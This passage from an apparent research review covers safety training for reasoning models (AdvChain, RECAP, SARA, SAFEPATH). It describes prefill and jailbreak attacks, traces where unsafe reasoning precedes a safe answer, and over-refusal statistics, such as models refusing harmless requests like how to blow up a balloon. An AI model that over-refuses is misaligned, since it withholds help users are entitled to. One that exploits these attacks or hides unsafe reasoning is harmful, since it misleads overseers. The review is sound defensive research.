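For the rewritten traces, a teacher model inserted a turn towards compliance into 150 of the original model's safe traces, and each model had to continue from there. This test favours AdvChain, because its training examples were made in a very similar way. On Qwen3 4B, its advantage over STAR-1 was only six requests out of 150.

AdvChain made the DeepSeek model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as more likely to refuse. Discriminability (d′), calculated from refusal rates on HarmBench and XSTest, was about 1.0 for the original model, 1.2 after STAR-1 training and 2.3 after AdvChain. Accuracy in mathematics and coding fell by at most two points.

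It is less clear that the written corrections caused the low over-refusal. The STAR-1 model in this comparison was apparently trained on 1,000 harmful requests and no harmless ones, whereas a fifth of AdvChain's examples are harmless. STAR-1's researchers had already reduced over-refusal by adding ordinary harmless examples. Zhu and colleagues found that a larger share of hesitation examples reduced over-refusal further, but this also put more harmless requests in the data. A fairer test would be to train a model on the same 800 harmful and 200 harmless requests with their original traces, without the inserted mistakes.

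### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

A safe final answer can follow unsafe reasoning. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, measure how often this happens. For each response to a harmful request, let r be 1 if the trace is safe and 0 if not, and let s be the same for the final answer. A trace counts as safe if at least one sentence recognises the harm and uses that to refuse, stop or redirect, or if a safety classifier finds the trace as a whole safe. Deceptive safety alignment is any case where

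r ≠ s

and its rate is the share of responses for which this holds. The definition covers safe reasoning before an unsafe answer too, though the opposite case is more common. Despite the name, the measure involves no test of intent. Human raters agreed with the automated classification in 92 of 100 cases.

On StrongREJECT, prefilling unsafe reasoning raised the rate from 2.6% to 33.2% for an 8B DeepSeek model based on Qwen3, and from 5.8% to 37.4% for a Gemma 4 model. Zhou and colleagues state that prefills raise the rate in every model, but in their results it fell slightly for a 14B DeepSeek model, from 26.2% to 25.6%. That model's reasoning and answers had both become less safe, so there were probably more cases where both were unsafe, which don't count toward the rate. A model that complied with everything, in both its reasoning and its answers, would therefore have a rate of zero.

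Rewarding only the final answer can leave unsafe reasoning in place. Zhou and colleagues trained the 8B model with their own version of RECAP and tested it with unsafe prefills. The model answered safely 99.4% of the time, but its reasoning and answer disagreed in 29.1% of responses. At most 0.6% of the answers were unsafe, so at least 28.5% of responses combined a safe answer with unsafe reasoning. The original model's reasoning and answer disagreed in 33.2% of responses, so the problem existed before RECAP training, which did not remove it.

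This matters most for downloaded models, whose users can usually read the trace, so Latif and colleagues count harmful help in a trace even when the final answer is a refusal.

### Rewarding safe reasoning

The remedy, called SARA (Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment), uses the same reinforcement learning algorithm as RECAP and also prefills half of the training requests with flawed reasoning. For a harmful request, the reward is

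R = ½ (T × E) + ½ A

T and A are a safety classifier's scores for the trace and the answer, from 0 to 1. E rewards early recognition of harm. If a trace has N sentences, and k of them come before the first sentence in which the model recognises the harm and acts on it, then E = 1 − k/N. If there is no such sentence, E is 0. For harmless requests, only the helpfulness of the answer counts.

Suppose the model writes four continuations of 20 sentences each, with these made-up scores:

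| Continuation | T | E | A | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises harm after 5 sentences, refuses | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Recognises harm after 15 sentences, refuses | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.575 |
| Never recognises harm, refuses | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Never recognises harm, complies | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward for the answer alone would give the first three responses the same score. With SARA, the refusal after unsafe reasoning earns less than the other two refusals. Its score is still above the group's average of 0.47, so training would make it slightly more likely here. Training would make it less likely only once the model produced better responses often enough to raise the average above its score. No term in the reward compares the trace with the answer, so training can make them consistent only by making both safe.

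### What the extra reward gained

Zhou and colleagues trained two DeepSeek models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, with each reward and with or without prefills. The first three columns of results are for StrongREJECT with unsafe prefills, and the last is for ordinary harmful requests without prefills. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | Trace recognises harm | Safe answer | Trace and answer agree | Trace recognises harm, no prefill |
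|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 53.4 | 87.9 | 66.8 | 56.6 |
| 8B, answer reward | 51.8 | 99.8 | 64.5 | 75.2 |
| 8B, answer reward and prefills (RECAP) | 57.8 | 99.4 | 70.9 | 71.0 |
| 8B, SARA reward | 62.9 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 89.0 |
| 8B, SARA reward and prefills | 75.1 | 97.4 | 85.3 | 72.8 |
| 14B, original | 32.9 | 53.7 | 74.4 | 33.8 |
| 14B, answer reward | 53.7 | 92.7 | 65.5 | 81.6 |
| 14B, answer reward and prefills (RECAP) | 70.9 | 99.0 | 80.5 | 75.8 |
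| 14B, SARA reward | 76.4 | 90.2 | 81.2 | 90.2 |
| 14B, SARA reward and prefills | 77.0 | 95.9 | 84.7 | 80.4 |

Compared with RECAP, SARA with prefills increased harm recognition in the trace by 17 points for the 8B model and 6 for the 14B model, but made the final answers slightly less safe. Out of 313 requests, the 8B model answered 8 unsafely, compared with 2 under RECAP, and the 14B model answered 13 unsafely, compared with 3. A developer who hides the trace from users might reasonably prefer RECAP.

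A simpler reward may avoid that drawback. When the researchers rewarded the 8B model only for the safety of the whole trace (T), 99.4% of its answers to prefilled requests were safe, the same as with RECAP. Its reasoning and answer agreed 84.4% of the time. It explicitly recognised harm in 64.2% of traces, fewer than with the full SARA reward.

With the SARA reward, training on prefills lowered the share of traces that recognised harm in the standard setup, where there is no prefill, from 89.0% to 72.8% for the 8B model and from 90.2% to 80.4% for the 14B model.

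The judge that detects recognition of harm also supplied part of the reward, so the models could have learned its quirks. However, two judges that weren't used in training found similar gains over RECAP, of 15 and 18 points, for the 8B model on the prefilled requests. But Ri and colleagues found that many sentences that look like safety deliberation don't affect the decision, and a model could earn SARA's reward by writing such sentences early. Deleting the sentence and checking whether the model still refuses would help to show whether it affected the decision.

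The same procedure produced the training and test prefills. On H-CoT, an attack on the model's reasoning that training hadn't included, the 8B model gave safe answers 52% of the time after SARA and 50% after RECAP, and the 14B model did so 56% of the time after either method. On OR-Bench-hard, a difficult over-refusal test, the 8B model answered more of the harmless requests after SARA than after RECAP (91.2% against 67.0%), but the 14B model answered slightly fewer (96.8% against 99.6%).

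### Training only a safe opening

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, train far less of the output. For each harmful request, the model learns to begin its trace with a fixed eight-token sentence that proposes thinking about safety first. If p₁ to p₈ are those tokens, training minimises

−Σₜ log π(pₜ | x, p₁, …, pₜ₋₁), for t from 1 to 8

Training sets no target for the rest of the trace or the answer. It took under five minutes and reduced the rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 49.2% to 10.4% for a 7B DeepSeek model and from 37.3% to 0.0% for an 8B one.

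A prefill replaces the safe opening that the model would otherwise write. When Jeung and colleagues prefilled a short compliant opening, training reduced the rate of harmful answers only from 26.2% to 18.6% for the 7B model and from 18.1% to 8.6% for the 8B model. Some protection remained, perhaps because the model can also write the safety sentence later in the trace. It did so more than eight times per response on average under PAIR, the attack that repeatedly rewrites the request, but the researchers don't report this count for prefills.

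Longer prefills were even harder to defend against. When Zhou and colleagues prefilled a compliant opening followed by 100 tokens of unsafe reasoning, SAFEPATH training lowered their 8B model's share of safe answers from 87.9% to 81.5%, but raised the 14B model's share from 53.7% to 61.7%.

Results without prefills vary as well. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that SAFEPATH hardly changed how often Qwen3 models gave harmful answers on HarmBench. The 4B model's rate went from 38.2% to 37.7%, and the 1.7B model's rose slightly. But *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested a 7B DeepSeek model that had to infer a harmful aim from scattered fragments of text, and found 18% of responses unsafe after SAFEPATH training and 45% after STAR-1 training.

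The safe opening can also act like a safety prompt that makes a model more likely to refuse any request. Ri and colleagues inserted it into the traces of untrained models. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model then complied with fewer difficult harmful requests (down from 47.3% to 31.9%) but refused more harmless ones (up from 38.5% to 71.9%). Its d′ fell from about 0.4 to −0.1, which means it refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones.

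### Reasoning switched off or left empty

Anyone running a reasoning model can also turn off the trace, either with a built-in switch in models such as Qwen3 or by prefilling an empty reasoning block. Like Jiang and colleagues, Jeung and colleagues found that an empty block made distilled DeepSeek models much safer. The rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell to zero, from 49.2% for the untrained 7B model and 19.8% for the untrained 32B model. Jeung and colleagues don't report over-refusal with the empty block, so the models may also have refused many harmless requests.

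Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, report that reasoning models become less safe only when their reasoning is on, and use a model with reasoning off as the teacher. A small classifier extracts the teacher's safety decision, and training then strengthens that decision in the reasoning model's activations before the trace begins.

However, the effect of turning reasoning on varies between models. Latif and colleagues found that it raised the share of unsafe final answers from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7B Qwen3 model, but only from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8B one. The smallest Qwen3 model gave unsafe answers 47.1% of the time even with reasoning off. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses slightly more often with extended thinking (99.06%) than in standard mode (98.45%).

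Ri and colleagues found that turning reasoning on left the majority decision unchanged on 70% to 97% of requests. With reasoning on, three of their four models complied more and the fourth, gpt-oss-20b, refused more. None improved on both harmful and harmless requests.

It is still unknown whether safety learned with reasoning carries over when reasoning is switched off or the trace is empty. No published test of AdvChain, SARA or SAFEPATH seems to cover these cases. SAFEPATH seems the most vulnerable because its eight tokens go in the trace, so an empty trace would leave them out. AdvChain and SARA also train the final answer, but always after some reasoning.

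Training may carry behaviour from one reasoning mode into the other. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that training with reasoning off improved accuracy largely because the model began to show its thinking behaviour in that mode. This result concerned problem-solving, not refusals, but it means that a safety test with reasoning off should check whether the model has moved its reasoning into the answer.

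Safety training without reasoning can make a model refuse too many harmless requests in its reasoning mode. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B on direct refusals with no reasoning, then tested it in its reasoning mode. Harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 36.1% to 5.8%, but refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 1.2% to 61.6%. Tests of whether safety training transfers between the two modes, in either direction, therefore need to include harmless requests.

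The table compares the four methods by what they train and how researchers tested them.

| Method | Training material | Part of the output trained | Edited traces tested | New in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | Requests, many with flawed prefills | Trace and answer, rewarded for the answer only | Prefilled, replaced and repeatedly reset traces | Source of the prefills; five kinds of jailbreak |
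| AdvChain | 1,000 traces with a mistake and its correction | Whole trace, including the mistake, and answer | Safe traces rewritten to turn towards compliance | Jailbreak test sets, but similar rewriting |
| SARA | 2,000 requests, half with flawed prefills | Trace and answer, both rewarded on harmful requests | Prefills made as in training | Requests; two other kinds of attack |
| SAFEPATH | Harmful requests with a safe opening; also mathematics for the 8B model | Eight opening tokens; full solutions in mathematics | One short compliant opening; longer prefills in later tests | Prefilling itself |

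## What consistent refusal costs in helpfulness

Besides refusing harmful requests, the phone company's model has to accept harmless questions, answer them well, reason through a billing problem and reply in JSON. Training for consistent refusal can damage any one of these four abilities without damaging the others.

### Four kinds of cost

Over-refusal is the loss of helpfulness that researchers measure most often. In *Refuse without Refusal*, a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on ordinary refusals declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. Models refuse harmless prompts about some subjects more often than others. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff*, Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mention Jewish people, compared with 8.6% of all harmless prompts in the same test.

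A model can also accept a harmless request but answer it worse than before, much as a safety prompt made some of Llama 2's good answers vaguer.

Refusal training can also weaken a model's reasoning. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small reasoning model s1.1-7B on 1,000 examples of short, direct refusals. Its accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from 81.4% to 10.2%.

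Finally, a model may stop following legitimate system prompts and prefills. If it restarts its reply after any prefill, it will break the phone company's JSON. It may also stop playing characters. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to answer as usual when biographical facts about Hitler came before a question. With output matching, the model stopped speaking as any of the 44 characters in the test, including harmless cultural icons. A museum's guide could lose the ability to speak as a historical figure. However, the facts came without an instruction to play a role, so the trained model might still follow one.

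Safer models don't always refuse more harmless requests. Across 21 open-weight models, *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests (r = −0.03). On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5 7B had low rates of both, at 0.8% and 0.2%, while Airavata had high rates of both, at 40.7% and 11.7%. There can still be a trade-off within a single model, because lowering its refusal criterion (c) makes it refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. The audit used each model's native chat template where one existed, so it doesn't show how either rate changes in other configurations.

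### How harmless wording becomes a cue for refusal

Most harmful requests contain a lot of harmless wording. A request for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers, shares much of its wording with any request for help making a video. Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so a model can learn to associate the harmless cues with refusing. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls these cues "refusal triggers".

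To find what triggered refusals, researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request, and kept a cleaned request only if GPT-4o answered it. They then took a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refuses and fine-tuned it on refusals alone, which raised its refusal rate on the cleaned requests from 3.6% to 100%. When harmless examples had 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71.4%. GPT-4o also reworded the cleaned requests until they shared little with the originals, and the model refused 45.4% of those, up from 2.0% before training. The closer a request was to the training data, the more likely the model was to refuse it.

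In *Refuse without Refusal*, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with an explanation of why it was harmful. In one version, they added a stock refusal sentence only to the roughly 51 replies whose requests contained "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", such as questions about photography, down from 88% without the refusal sentence. The rate for "steal" stayed at 64%. The effect was less specific for "money", where the rate fell from 60% to 42% or lower whichever word's requests got the refusal sentence.

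Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the spread through learning dynamics, the study of how training on one example changes a model's predictions on another. After a small training step on request x with reply y, the log-probability of y for another request x′ changes by approximately

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's token scores. K measures how strongly a change to the model that affects x also affects x′, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. If K is large for a harmful request and a harmless look-alike, teaching the model to refuse one also teaches it to refuse the other.

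Lu and colleagues estimated K for the first token of the reply, using 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary instructions. K between the harmful requests and the look-alikes was high and stayed high throughout safety training. Ordinary training therefore taught the model to refuse without making it treat these two groups differently.

Correct answers to look-alikes don't fully solve the problem. When Lu and colleagues added the 250 harmless XSTest requests to the safety training of Qwen2.5 7B, the model still refused about 26% of those same requests, compared with 34% without them. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer an explanation. They define a model's preference for refusing request x as

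m(x) = log π(refusal | x) − log π(answer | x)

Let ḡ be the average gradient from harmful examples, g_r the gradient for refusing a harmless look-alike, and g_a the gradient for answering it. With learning rate η, a training step on the harmful examples changes m, the model's preference for refusing the look-alike over answering it, by about η(g_r − g_a) · ḡ. Refusals resemble one another, so the harmful gradients point in similar directions and add up. In Llama 2 7B, they were also closer to g_r than to g_a. Training on harmful examples therefore tends to make the model more likely to refuse look-alikes, even when every look-alike in the data has the right answer.

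### Whether an altered configuration can become a cue

The same thing could happen with a feature of the configuration. In the recovery training by Qi and colleagues, only safety examples had partly written replies, so an average batch of 80 examples looked like this:

| Start of the reply | Examples per batch | Ending in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Partly written | 8 | 8 (100%) |
| Empty | 72 | 8 (11%) |

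The presence of a partly written reply and the harmful content of that reply therefore both predict refusal perfectly, and the loss does not favor either cue. If half of the ordinary examples also had partly written replies, 8 of 40 examples in each row would end in refusal, and the presence of a partly written reply would not predict refusal by itself.

Training on altered templates could also have taught Vicuna to treat an unusual template as a reason to refuse. Every example in Jiang and colleagues' main experiment ended in a refusal, while Vicuna had learned to answer ordinary questions in its own template.

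Indirect evidence suggests that models pick up such cues. In one *Refuse without Refusal* experiment, starting every safety reply with a neutral phrase reduced the share of harmless XSTest requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 71% to 44%. But the model learned to write that phrase itself, so a template or prefill might have a different effect.

A direct test would send harmless requests through the same altered configurations as the harmful ones. For prefills, a tester could use the first words of a good answer from the original model, so that a refusal couldn't be a response to harmful text. Some requests should be plainly innocent, to detect a model that refuses after any prefill. The tester should also check that the reply continues the prefill properly, because a model can fail to do so without refusing, for example by breaking the JSON format.

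The original model needs the same test, since a new configuration may change its refusals too. If F(k) is the share of harmless requests refused in configuration k, and k₀ is the standard setup, the effect of training is

[F_trained(k) − F_trained(k₀)] − [F_original(k) − F_original(k₀)]

In the *PsychoSafe* results for a safety prompt, this difference is 5.6 − 10.8 = −5.2 percentage points for the 27B model and 13.2 − 14.0 = −0.8 for the 35B model. By this measure, tuning didn't make the safety prompt a stronger cue, although the 35B model's refusal criterion suggests it did.

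Comparable results for templates and prefills are hard to find:

| What changes | Studies that trained against it or tested it after training | Harmless requests under the same change |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | *PsychoSafe* | Tested before and after training |
| Chat template | Jiang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | No separate results |
| Start of the reply | Qi and colleagues; Gautam and colleagues; Xue and colleagues | No separate results |
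| Start of the reasoning | Peng and colleagues | One worked example |
| Wording of the request | Irpan and colleagues | 105 requests in jailbreak-like wording |

Irpan and colleagues come closest to measuring the loss of helpfulness, using harmless requests from WildJailbreak that imitate the style of jailbreaks. These requests change only the user's message, not the chat template, system prompt or prefill. The scores record only whether the model refused, so a poor answer counts as a success. The researchers warn that consistency training might teach a model to ignore too much of its input, and that their tests may have missed a loss of attention to detail.

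### Matching the harmless examples to the harmful ones

Xue and colleagues replaced the usual set of about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca with 248 harmless examples built from the refusal triggers. They compared the two sets in supervised fine-tuning, recovery training and reinforcement learning. The first three results columns show refusals of harmless requests from the Koala chat questions, the GSM8K mathematics problems and the difficult part of OR-Bench. The last column shows the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, measured with prefills in the case of recovery training. All figures are percentages.

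| Training and harmless data | Koala | GSM8K | OR-Bench-Hard | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | 5.0 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 84.6 |
| Fine-tuning, Alpaca | 57.2 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning, matched | 21.1 | 1.0 | 59.2 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, Alpaca | 6.7 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 0.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, matched | 4.4 | 0.0 | 57.1 | 9.7 |
| Llama 2, before training | 7.8 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 62.4 |
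| Recovery training, Alpaca | 33.3 | 51.2 | 99.9 | 3.3 |
| Recovery training, matched | 12.2 | 1.0 | 55.3 | 5.8 |

Matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal, with a small loss of safety. Every trained model still refused more than half of the OR-Bench-Hard requests.

The Alpaca results for Llama 2 look too bad to be typical of recovery training. Qi and colleagues found only a small fall in AlpacaEval win rate after similar training, which would be surprising if their model had refused a third of ordinary chat questions. Either the two training runs differed in some important way, or the keyword search Xue and colleagues used to detect refusals counted some real answers as refusals.

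In the recovery training, too, only harmful examples had a partly written reply. A developer could also pair each harmful example that has an altered chat template, system prompt or prefill with a harmless one altered in the same way.

### Explaining instead of apologising

*Refuse without Refusal* changes the target replies instead of the requests. It splits each refusal into a stock statement, such as an apology, and a rationale that explains the problem. It trains base models on 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary instructions, varying only the replies to the harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests answered, first for harmless XSTest requests and then for harmful MaliciousInstruct requests.

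| Safety replies | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and rationale | 39 / 2 | 49 / 0 |
| Stock refusal alone | 48 / 2 | 56 / 1 |
| Rationale alone | 71 / 6 | 75 / 6 |
| Rationale alone, in generic terms | 66 / 2 | 69 / 3 |
| Rationale alone, naming the requested act | 80 / 5 | 83 / 8 |

The most specific rationales worked best on harmless requests. For Llama, they raised discriminability (d′) from about 1.8 with the standard refusals to 2.5, so the model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones rather than just answering more of both. Safety still fell slightly, with the largest drop for Mistral.

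On four sets of harmful requests that included jailbreaks, models trained on rationales alone complied about as often as those trained on full refusals (20% and 21%, respectively, for Llama). Those tests didn't target prefills, so recovery training with rationales would need its own test. A rationale may follow a partly written harmful reply more naturally than an apology would, but a model could also treat the rationale as a warning and then continue the harmful reply.

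### Separating look-alikes from harmful requests

Lu and colleagues try to reduce K, the link between harmful requests and look-alikes, before any safety training. They call this Discernment via Contrastive Refinement:

1. They take 250 harmless requests from XSTest and 500 harmful ones.
2. At a middle layer of the model, a contrastive loss pulls activations for requests of the same kind together and pushes the two kinds apart. It pushes hardest on pairs that the model confuses most. The later layers stay fixed.
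3. They then do ordinary safety training on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies.

The table compares this with ordinary safety training alone, and with adding the harmless XSTest requests to the ordinary training data. The middle columns show the percentage of harmless requests answered. "Safe" is the percentage of harmful requests that got a safe response, and the last column is the AlpacaEval win rate against the model with ordinary safety training.

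| Model and training | XSTest | OR-Bench | PHTest | Safe | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 66 | 34 | 80 | 95 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, added requests | 74 | 53 | 83 | 95 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, contrastive | 93 | 71 | 91 | 94 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 79 | 59 | 85 | 93 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, added requests | 84 | 59 | 85 | 91 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, contrastive | 93 | 85 | 90 | 91 | 46.0 |

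The XSTest scores partly reflect training on the same requests, but the models had not seen OR-Bench or PHTest before. The gain came with somewhat worse answers, and Llama's accuracy fell by five points on one science test and six on another.

Chen and colleagues combine a contrastive loss with a change to the gradients. They find the ten directions that best describe the gradients from harmful examples and remove them from each look-alike's gradient. If P projects onto these directions, the gradient g_a becomes g_a − Pg_a. For example, if the harmful gradients all lie along the first of two axes and a look-alike's gradient is (0.3, 0.8), training uses (0, 0.8). The model then learns to answer look-alikes while depending less on the directions that refusals dominate.

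Chen and colleagues trained on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless ones that look harmful. In their test, Llama 2 7B originally answered 26.5% of the OR-Bench-Hard requests. It answered 66.0% after plain fine-tuning on these examples, 73.0% after their version of contrastive refinement and 77.0% after the new method. Most of the improvement therefore came from good training examples. Gemma 7B answered 72.0% of XSTest requests after contrastive refinement, compared with 80.9% after plain fine-tuning. But Chen and colleagues started from chat models that already had safety training, whereas Lu and colleagues designed contrastive refinement to come before safety training.

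### Limiting the loss of reasoning ability

Safety training can reduce a model's reasoning ability, a loss often called the "safety tax". Xie and colleagues suspect that this happens because safety examples usually come from another model with a different style. To reduce this loss, they have the model being trained rewrite each reasoning trace and answer in its own words. If a rewrite runs too long or comments on the instructions, they use the original text instead. The table shows average results for s1.1-7B, in percent, on four reasoning tests and on three sets of harmful requests.

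| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safety, original data | Safety, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered much of the loss for two data sets, but all three models still scored 9 to 16 points lower on reasoning than the original model. The 3.4-point gain for STAR-1 may be noise, since two of the researchers' other experiments seem to include a model trained on 600 original examples, and its accuracy was 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other.

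Those results come from updating all the weights, and the training method may matter as much as the data. When the researchers trained only a small set of added weights on the rewritten DirectRefusal data, reasoning averaged 59.2% and safety 98.7%, with no measurable loss in reasoning. The same method with the original data left all three safety scores unchanged, which suggests that this run barely trained the model and so isn't a fair comparison.

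The size of the loss also varies between studies. The STAR-1 paper reports an average of only 1.1%. Xie and colleagues limited reasoning and answer together to 5,000 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of any model that wrote longer responses.

Better reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce over-refusal. The original s1.1-7B refused none of the harmless XSTest requests, but it refused about half after training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1. Xie and colleagues blame the fixed refusal wording in the training data, but they don't report separate XSTest results for the rewritten versions of that data.

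### Why the costs don't share a scale

The three most common tests of helpfulness each cover only part of the cost:

| Cost | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | Rarely shows it | Rarely shows it | Measures it for look-alikes |
| Poorer answers | Measures it, with few questions | Measures it against a chosen reference | Misses it |
| Weaker reasoning | Shows it only in part | Shows it only in part | Misses it |
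| Less obedience to operators | Misses system prompts and prefills | Misses system prompts and prefills | Misses it |

Vicuna's small drop on MT-Bench after template training therefore can't be compared with Llama 2's small drop on AlpacaEval after recovery training. Even two AlpacaEval scores may not be comparable, because Qi and colleagues compared their models with an older OpenAI model, while Lu and colleagues used their own safety-tuned model as the reference.

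A model can answer most of XSTest's harmless requests and still give worse answers in general. Lu and colleagues also tested Surgical, a method that removes an over-refusal direction from a model's activations. Qwen2.5 7B answered 93% of harmless XSTest requests with either Surgical or contrastive refinement, but its AlpacaEval win rate was 35.7% with Surgical and 45.8% with contrastive refinement.

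Multiple-choice tests can also miss refusals. Lu and colleagues scored theirs from the probabilities of the answer letters, so a model that would refuse to answer in conversation could still get full marks.

Results for the same model on the same test also vary with the scoring. Xue and colleagues used keyword search and found that Llama 2 7B refused 4.9% of OR-Bench-Hard requests. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the judge on a held-out part of the test and found that the model failed to comply with 73.5%. For XSTest, *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* reports an over-refusal rate of 9.8% for the model, and Chen and colleagues report 20.0%. That first paper's XSTest rates are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests that its researchers divided by all 450 requests instead of the 250 harmless ones. Dividing by 250 gives 17.6%, which is much closer to 20.0%.

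To compare methods fairly, a developer would have to train the same model with each one and run the same tests with the same judge. The tests would need to include operator instructions, such as those Mu and colleagues collected for RealGuardrails, and harmless prefills that the model should continue.
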